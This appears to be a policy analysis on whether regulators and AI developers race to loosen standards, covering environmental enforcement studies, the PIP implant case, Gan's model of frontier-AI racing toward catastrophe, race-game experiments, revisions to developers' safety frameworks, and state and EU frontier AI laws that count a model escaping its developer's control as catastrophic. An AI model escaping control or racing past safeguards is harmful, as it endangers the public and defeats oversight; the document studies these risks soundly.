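Other researchers did find one-sided patterns, but in opposite directions. Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) found that, in surface mining, states relaxed when they had been stricter than their rivals but did not tighten when they had been laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet's study of pollution spending had found the reverse. Most recently, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* used a much longer run of data and found the pattern that the race theory predicts in both mining and air pollution. In mining, the pattern was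 stronger under Republican presidents.

| Study | Measure | Period | Whom states followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Industry's spending on pollution control | 1977–1986, 1988–1994 | Stricter states |
| Woods | Violations and shutdown orders per mine | 1987–1999 | Laxer states |
| Konisky | Inspections and enforcement actions per facility | 1985–2000 | Both |
| Konisky and Woods | Enforcement of mining and air pollution law | 35 years | Laxer states |

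The enforcement studies deserve more weight than the one on spending, because state officials decide directly how often to inspect. Enforcement figures are also flawed, because violations fall when mines become cleaner as well as when enforcement weakens. Still, the longest data set suggests a race to lower standards, and it is the best evidence of one in any of these fields.

It is less clear that fear of losing industry drives the pattern. If it did, states with small, slow-growing economies or easily moved factories should follow their rivals most closely. Konisky found modest support for this among states with small economies, but none for the other traits he tested. In several cases, only the states with the least to fear responded to their rivals. Millimet thinks a better explanation may be yardstick competition, in which people judge their state's officials by comparing them with those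 in neighbouring states. Engel's survey fits that account, since regulators strongly agreed that their standards should be about as strict as those of nearby states.

A later survey by Konisky suggests that competition does more to prevent tightening than to cause loosening. In 2005 he wrote to 1,459 senior managers in state environmental agencies, and about a third replied. Almost 60% said that worry about the effect on industry had been fairly or very important in discouraging a stricter standard. Just over a quarter said the same about decisions to allow more pollution. These are officials' own accounts, and those who replied may not be typical. But if the accounts are accurate, competition does much of its damage by keeping agencies from adopting stricter rules, and a search for loosened standards would miss it.

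Some states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) used the timing and breadth of these laws to study why they spread. It found that states responded to the policies of adjoining states and to costs in a wider group of economic peers, so competition appears to have played a part. However, in a 1998 survey that Millimet describes, 11 of the 38 states that replied had at least one air quality standard stricter than the federal one.

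The main evidence against a race to lower standards comes from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy. If states raced whenever they could, pollution should have got worse. Several studies found that it did not, and one found that sulphur dioxide emissions fell. However, the economist Arik Levinson pointed out that this does not rule out a race, because emissions might have fallen faster without the competition.

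Levinson also found that a court ruling set off competition between states. Until 1992, a state could keep out other states' hazardous waste by taxing it more heavily than its own. The Supreme Court then ruled that states must tax both at the same rate, and states began to adjust their disposal taxes in response to one another. They had an incentive to raise these taxes, because a state with a low tax risked attracting waste from its neighbours.

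### Breast implants and hired certifiers

In medical devices, the competing authorities were private companies. Under EU rules from the 1990s, the maker of a high-risk device chose and paid a "notified body", a certifier authorised by a national government. A certificate from any notified body allowed the maker to sell the device throughout the EU, so certifiers competed for business from the companies whose devices they assessed.

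Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel and hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants.

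A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the unapproved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or check a manufacturer's business records. They had to act, however, on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

The scandal showed how little a certificate could mean, but it is weak evidence of a race to lower standards. PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, and nothing in the case shows that TÜV Rheinland lowered its standards to keep a client or that a rival had lowered them first. It is only a reasonable guess that a certifier that made unannounced visits and asked for invoices would have lost business to one that didn't.

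EU lawmakers responded as if manufacturers' shopping among certifiers were part of the problem. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, bars manufacturers from applying to two certifiers at once for the same assessment and requires them to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. It also requires surprise audits at least once every five years. The stricter certification took longer, and in 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because certifiers could not handle the volume.

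### California's cars

California could set the car standards that Vogel described because federal law makes an exception for it. Since the 1960s, the law has let the state, which had severe smog in Los Angeles, apply for permission to set stricter limits on car emissions than the national ones. Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's limits, and many have, but they cannot write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of limits in the United States.

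Vogel described the same effect in Europe. German carmakers that exported to the United States had already learned to build cars with catalytic converters, and in the 1980s Germany pressed for stricter emission limits across the European Community. Countries whose carmakers sold mostly at home opposed this.

Fredriksson and Millimet tested whether California had an unusually large influence on other states' environmental policy in general, and found at best a minor one. This doesn't contradict Vogel, because they looked at what factories spent on pollution control. As Swire pointed out, a large market pulls up standards mainly for products, so the effect seems to be real but narrow.

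California's ability to use its large market to influence vehicle standards depends partly on federal approval. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that revoked that approval for three of the state's vehicle rules, and California sued. The state's authority to set those rules was then in dispute, even though its market was still large.

### Finding a race in the records

Outside California, the published rules would have revealed almost nothing about differences in standards. State and federal bank examiners used the same rating scale, the states enforced the same federal pollution laws, and TÜV Rheinland worked under the same directive as its competitors. The differences were in judgement and effort. A test for a race must track how regulators respond to each other over time, and only the enforcement studies do this. The bank study found a lasting difference between state and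 federal examiners, which could have existed for decades without either reacting to the other.

Both findings relied on records of individual decisions. Agarwal and colleagues could measure the gap because the Federal Reserve had recorded the date, examining agency and rating of each examination over 15 years. Outsiders could hardly have done the same, since the public doesn't know the exact rotation schedule for each bank. Lucca, one of the researchers, worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

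Konisky drew on a database kept by the federal Environmental Protection Agency, but he also needed the number of regulated plants in each state, because 500 inspections are a lot for 1,000 plants and very few for 10,000. For air pollution he estimated that number from the number of manufacturing establishments, so those inspection rates are approximate. Results also came slowly. His data ended in 2000 and the article appeared in 2007, and the one-sided pattern in air enforcement emerged only from the 35-year study.

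State officials could compare their enforcement with other states' without the research. In Konisky's survey, only about a tenth of respondents were unsure how their state compared, and more than 60% said that other states' actions influenced their own.

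## Do AI developers loosen their own limits when rivals do?

AI developers have had written safety frameworks only since 2023, so nobody can yet do for them what a 35-year study did for American states, where it found a race. The evidence comes from economic theory, from experiments in which people play rival developers, and from the frameworks, since developers often explain why they changed a rule.

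### A race with a shared danger

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race in which the value of arriving first can make developers less careful. Gan (2026) builds on such work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asking how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common rule. In Gan's model, developers choose a speed rather than a safety threshold, but the two are closely connected because a threshold that halts work until safeguards are ready also slows development.

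Three developers race through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge grows with time, and in the baseline a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, so a developer that hurries reaches the most dangerous stages knowing less about how to control its models.

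A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all three. If they avoid one, a single developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. Developer n's payoff is

U_n = e^(−H) × e^(−rT_n) × (Πp_n + B)

where e^(−H) is the chance of getting through without a catastrophe, T_n the month in which developer n finishes, r the monthly discount rate, Π the prize, p_n the chance of winning it and B what the developer keeps whoever wins. The total hazard H is the average of the hazards that the three chosen speeds create. A head start of one year multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

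Let V be the hazard that the developers would avoid if they all took one month longer, so that a V of 1% lowers H by 0.01. Under a common rule they finish together whatever the pace, and nobody's odds of winning change. Waiting then costs them only the discount rate. A developer deciding alone gets a much worse bargain, because its own delay removes only a third of V and costs it some of its chance at the prize as well. Gan's conditions for accepting another month are

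- under a common rule: V ≥ r
- for one of N racing developers: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how strongly the prize rewards early arrival and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With three developers, the hurdle is 0.25% under the common rule and 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, in the race. If another month would lower the hazard by 3%, the three would gladly agree to wait, but none of them would wait alone.

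The hurdle rises for two reasons. First, a developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, as in the three-domain example, and this externality turns r into Nr. Second, developers compete for the prize, much as a loosened domain draws 15 units of activity from each strict rival. The table gives the result with both effects, each alone, and neither.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
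|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only: no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The research share falls more than 800-fold, but the takeoff lengthens only about fourfold because computing power doubles every six months in the model and a slow developer has far more of it later. The table also shows that the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard gives every private gain three times the weight it should have, including the gain from beating a rival. How much of the race Gan attributes to the contest therefore depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but removing it second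 closes only 39%.

These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the strength of the contest so that racing developers use exactly half of their computing power for capability. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, though Gan reasonably replies that the risk during a very fast takeoff should be higher than an estimate that covers every possible future.

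The more important assumption is that delay improves safety because researchers learn useful things about it over time. If they did not, going slowly would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, so racing developers would not choose it and a common rule would not require it.

### What restraint by one developer achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if only one developer adopts the common rule's slow pace. Its rivals slow down from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same pace would achieve if it bound everyone. By Gan's formula for the prize, the restrained developer's chance of winning falls from a third to about 1%.

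Requiring developers to do more safety work lowers the risk far less without a common rule on pace. If all three developers must devote 25% of their computing power to safety, they put the remaining 75% into capability, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on pace, with the same share for safety, would bring it to 4.1%. This result resembles Revesz's warning that a minimum standard in one area shifts competition to another. It is also why Gan expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

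The number of competitors also matters. Each developer spends 11% on capability when there are two developers and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. This result assumes that an extra developer leaves the total hazard unchanged at any given pace. If each new developer adds its own full hazard, developers may individually slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

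A surprising remedy in the model is for all developers to publish their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would slow to the common pace. Gan is cautious about this result because real publication is late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it.

### People playing the race

Theory assumes developers respond to their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched pairs of people play a much simpler race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average length was nine rounds.

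*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reused the game and set out its payoffs. A Safe move earned 1.0 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe move earned 2.4 or 2.0. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything, a risk that losers did not face. The probability was the share of rounds the winner had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

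The expected payoffs for a nine-round race show what players were up against, if each simply sticks to one kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, as loosening is for A, B and C. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival's plan, which looks more like the depositors deciding whether to join a bank run. But here the outcome in which both players stay Safe is easily upset. Even at 90%, a player who plays Unsafe for just one round against an always-Safe rival wins by half a step, runs only a 10% risk and has an expected payoff of about 99. The rival can protect itself by answering with an Unsafe move of its own.

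Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. A separate measure of each person's willingness to take risks also did not predict who would play Unsafe.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Most clearly, people played Unsafe more often after their rival had. The coefficient was 0.607 or 0.640, depending on whether the analysis included the player's own first move. At 0.607, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. People whose first move was Unsafe also tended to keep playing Unsafe.

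The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had played Safe in the previous round, those further ahead were less likely to play Unsafe, but the effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the other. The effect also disappeared when the player had played Unsafe in the previous round.

The finding about rivals' moves deserves some weight because it is large and appears in every version of the analysis, but it came from a search made after the planned tests had failed. The researchers also did not assign rivals' moves at random. The two players had been reacting to each other since the first round, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom, as it is with neighbouring states. Answering an Unsafe move with another was also often sensible under these rules. The experiment therefore suggests that people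 recognise and follow such incentives, but it does not show that real developers face them.

The game also leaves out externalities, which are half of Gan's theory, because an Unsafe player endangered only their own winnings. That makes the amount of Unsafe play more striking, because it fits the three-domain example, where a race can start even when each domain bears all the harm it causes, provided the reward is big enough.

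### Language models in the same game

Developers increasingly hand work to AI agents, and researchers often use language models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Pham and colleagues had seven models play the same race and extended it to up to five players. Before interpreting any moves, they tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about its rules, the state of play and the payoffs.

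The models often recalled the rules well but lost track of the race or miscalculated what a move was worth. Giving a model the correct arithmetic could change its later play, as could changing the codes it used for its answers, even though the game stayed the same. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to risk, to their rivals and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, whereas Gan predicted that more developers would make each one race harder.

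These results neither confirm nor contradict the human ones, because a player that does not know whether it is ahead reveals little about the fear of falling behind. The results do give a reason to distrust simulations of AI races that report only how often models chose the unsafe option.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Real frameworks offer better evidence because developers record what they changed and sometimes cite competitors as the reason. For each threshold, a table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separately lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

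Anthropic's own plans differ most from its industry-wide recommendations when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic thinks every developer at that threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans are ambitious, but it can carry them out without being sure of that result. They include research on new forms of security, complete logs of important development work and tests of whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

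Anthropic's earlier policies promised more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic introduced the current division into two lists on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

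This change loosened the required action. Anthropic kept its existing protections against the misuse of models for biological and chemical weapons, and it added regular risk reports, some of which outsiders must review. But if it reaches a future threshold, it no longer has to stop until it can show that the risk is acceptable. The rewrite also removed cyberattacks from the list of threatening capabilities. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 2.2 had named them as a possible threshold, with the level to be set later.

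Anthropic's explanation for the rewrite comes close to describing a race. The company said it worried that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

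Anthropic would probably not have dropped the promise to pause if it had expected its rivals to be equally strict, so the change meets the test for a race. Anthropic also rewrote the policy because fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. That explains why it now asks for a convincing argument instead of particular controls, but only the expected behaviour of rivals explains why it would go ahead without such an argument. The situation it feared had not yet arisen, so Anthropic was responding to what it expected competitors to do rather than to anything they had done.

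*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the rewrite, argues that people had misread the old promise. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This weakens the charge of bad faith, but if anything it strengthens the evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic's restraint had depended on its rivals from the beginning.

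In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change openly. He also says Anthropic's first policy helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Developers, like the American states in Konisky's study, seem able to follow a strict rival as well as a lax one.

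Gan's model casts some doubt on Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe. In the model, one developer's restraint always left that developer much worse off, but it lowered the overall risk in every case Gan tried. Their conclusions differ because Gan assumes that all developers are equally dangerous at a given speed, whereas Anthropic believes it is safer than those who would replace it. If Anthropic is right, its absence from the frontier could do harm that the model leaves out. However, developers can't all be safer than their rivals, and each has an interest in believing that it is.

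### Changes without a rival in sight

Most of Anthropic's other revisions fail the test for a race. The policy's changelog includes several that let more risk through, or could do so:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A threshold for autonomous abilities leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | Those abilities did not call for the stronger standard |
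| October 2024 | The basic security standard no longer covers distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers | Models at that level were not yet dangerous enough |
| March 2025 | Anthropic need not define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | New dangers do not arrive in neat levels |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research does not count a speed-up from AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

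None of these reasons involves a competitor. Anthropic was open about competition in February 2026, so it is less likely to have been hiding that motive in these smaller changes. Some of its revisions also tightened its limits. The October 2024 version added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the March 2025 version added one for weapons programmes run by states with moderate resources.

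The July change shows how much can depend on a definition. A model or trend crosses the threshold if AI research is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9 in a year, so a doubled pace would multiply it by 81, which is two years' growth in one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the company's unredacted August risk report and calculated an actual speed-up of 1.97. At that pace, the computing power in the example would multiply by about 76 instead of 81.

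A result that close to the threshold leaves much to judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. It considers it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they had not. The new definition had taken effect a week earlier. There is no sign that Anthropic chose it with a rival in mind, and the company disclosed it in the changelog and in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

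### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its *Preparedness Framework* ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The first version, from December 2023, had four levels of risk. The April 2025 version reduced them to two, moved the risk of mass persuasion to other policies, and allowed OpenAI to adjust its required safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. Under this reasoning, known as "marginal risk," one more model with a dangerous capability may add little harm if that capability is already available elsewhere.

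To use the permission, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that its own change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition limits how far a race could lower safeguards. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards rate seven out of ten and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards rated four. OpenAI could drop to five. A rival with the same clause could not respond by going lower, because its safeguards would have to stay above OpenAI's. Two developers that followed the clause could not push each other's safeguards down, but a third without one could lead both to drop to just above its own level. The safeguards would also have to be comparable on a single scale, and Anterola and colleagues found that developers' thresholds mostly are not.

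Google DeepMind's condition is vaguer. Its September 2025 framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, promises effective protection for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That sentence concerns what safeguards can achieve, but the February 2025 version also said that the company's own adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify which organisations were relevant, or how much weaker a rival's protection would have to be to affect that decision.

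By the test for a race, both clauses are preparations for loosening. Each company expected that a rival might be lax and gave itself permission in advance to loosen its own limits, and neither had to weaken a safeguard to do so. All three leading developers now have such a clause. The order in which they adopted them doesn't show that one copied another, since all three were responding to the same problem and Anthropic's explanation doesn't single out OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may remove its clause.

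### Promises to be strict if others are

Anthropic's current policy also contains clauses that work in the opposite direction, in an appendix on competitors. They cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
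- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and will delay its own work until it can.
- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

The second promise could, in principle, stop the race between A, B and C. Each would promise to stay strict as long as the other two did, and to loosen if either loosened. A domain thinking of loosening could no longer expect 48, because the others would follow and leave it with −6, so it would do better to stay strict and keep 30. This would work only if the promises were believable and the domains could see one another's conduct.

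Anthropic's version applies only under strict conditions, and a single careless or merely secretive competitor would release the company from it. The first promise is similarly weak because it holds only while Anthropic is well ahead, when pressure from competitors is lowest. Neither promise applies in the most likely case, where several developers are close together and some of them are hard to judge.

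### Has anyone used these clauses?

No developer is known to have invoked a clause that lets it weaken safeguards because of a rival. If one did, there should be a record. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. If Anthropic relied on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk was high, it would have to describe in a risk report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If that argument played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would have to approve the report. Anthropic had less need of the argument in August because it had judged the risk from its models to be low.

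The two promises to delay came closer to applying in November 2026. They cover "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its general rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covered only that model.

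By 12 November Anthropic was still evaluating what the determination meant, and Zinner had found no separate announcement of it on the company's website. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even with the threshold met, Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors before either promise applied.

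### Restraint that costs something

The best evidence against a simple race is that Anthropic has sometimes slowed down when no clause required it to. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay is at least six weeks, that no security incident prompted it, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

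Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, although partners had a preview in April. He said the delay had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He cites it among decisions that put Anthropic at a disadvantage in his reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, an exchange that Mowshowitz covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin points to the February rewrite and to a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, which he says has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally.

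Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's November delay, because no outsider saw the original schedule and none will see when training starts. It adds that the company's products came out on time and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news. But it also gives a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and had warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

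Gan's model may explain why a developer would accept delays like these but refuse to promise a pause. At the strength of contest Gan assumes, finishing six weeks after two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of the prize from 33% to about 31%, and finishing four months after them lowers it to about 27%. Keeping to the common rule's pace while the others race lowers it to about 1%. Short delays are therefore compatible with a race, and one would expect them from a developer that cares about safety and also wants to win.

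## Are governments competing to loosen AI rules?

Governments could race as developers do, by weakening AI laws to attract companies or to help their own companies keep up with foreign ones. Four laws matter most for frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

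### What the four laws require

The state columns in the table below follow the text of the laws, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is the version the state Senate passed. The EU column follows *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, except for the fines, which come from the EU Act itself.

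| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or of smaller models that the Commission designates |
| What harm counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California | Same as California | No such minimum: one death, disrupted infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights can count |
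| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | As in California, without whistleblower protection; also register and help pay for the regulator | As in California; also register, pay fees and hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
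| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws also count an incident as catastrophic only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with almost no human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

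The EU's rules reach further in almost every respect. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about 15 more trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold would cover all of them, while the states' threshold would cover only the three largest. Both counts probably miss recent models whose training compute is unknown. The gap in fines is even wider. The Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion, while California could fine it $1 million per violation.

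Each of the three state laws requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety thresholds, but none sets a threshold itself. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of that state's bill, acknowledges that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer that raises a trigger or drops a safeguard complies with all three laws as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. So the laws would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

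Laws under which a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework may encourage it to promise less, because a strict framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. That would explain why a company might keep a weaker framework for legal purposes, as Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing.

### New York moves towards California

New York changed its AI law after California passed a weaker one. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

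The amendment replaced much of New York's text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final act had lower fines than the original proposal and omitted the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

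The test for who is covered also changed. The original act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, but most duties now depend on the developer's revenue. A start-up with revenue of $200 million that spent $150 million on such a model would have faced the full set of duties under the original act. Now it only has to publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents.

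But the amendment also tightened some rules. CSIS notes that it added loss of control to the list of risks and lowered the number of deaths that makes an incident catastrophic from 100 to 50. New York also kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and higher fines for repeated violations.

The order of events is consistent with a race to loosen rules, but New York had little incentive to race. The act covers any model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. As with the EU's Act, a developer that moved away but kept customers there would still be covered, so a looser law would do little to attract or keep developers. No developer is known to have left the state over the original act. New York also loosened its rules only to roughly California's level, which suggests that it wanted to match California more than to undercut it.

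California had already weakened its own bill, SB 53. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter one, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the changes lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made assessments of risk from internal use confidential.

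California made these changes under pressure from industry, not to follow a laxer state. New York's legislature had just passed a bill that was stricter in several ways. Business groups such as the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed California's bill, although Anthropic supported it. This fits Konisky's survey, in which worry about industry did more to discourage stricter standards than to loosen existing ones.

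CSIS found that Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their views on both American state bills and the EU's rules, and that many of the same academics and campaigners took part in both. CSIS attributes the laws' similarity to this overlap and doubts that other governments were just copying the EU. If CSIS is right, several states could weaken their bills in the same year without reacting to one another. A common minimum standard would stop states from undercutting each other, but companies could still lobby whoever sets it.

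### Illinois adds audits

Illinois, the third state to legislate, copied much of the first two laws but also added duties. In a race to the bottom, it should have copied their weakest parts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law. Among the added duties, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights an annual independent audit, which the other two states had considered and dropped, and stronger rules on internal whistleblowing.

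The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has met the law's transparency duties, which include following its own safety framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report covers any significant failures and how well the developer's internal controls work. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

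The Senate's text contains some protection against friendly auditors. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch the next year, which leaves room for assessor shopping. Illinois has no equivalent of the EU rule requiring medical device makers to disclose earlier refusals. The audit also tests compliance rather than safety, so a developer can pass by following a weak framework.

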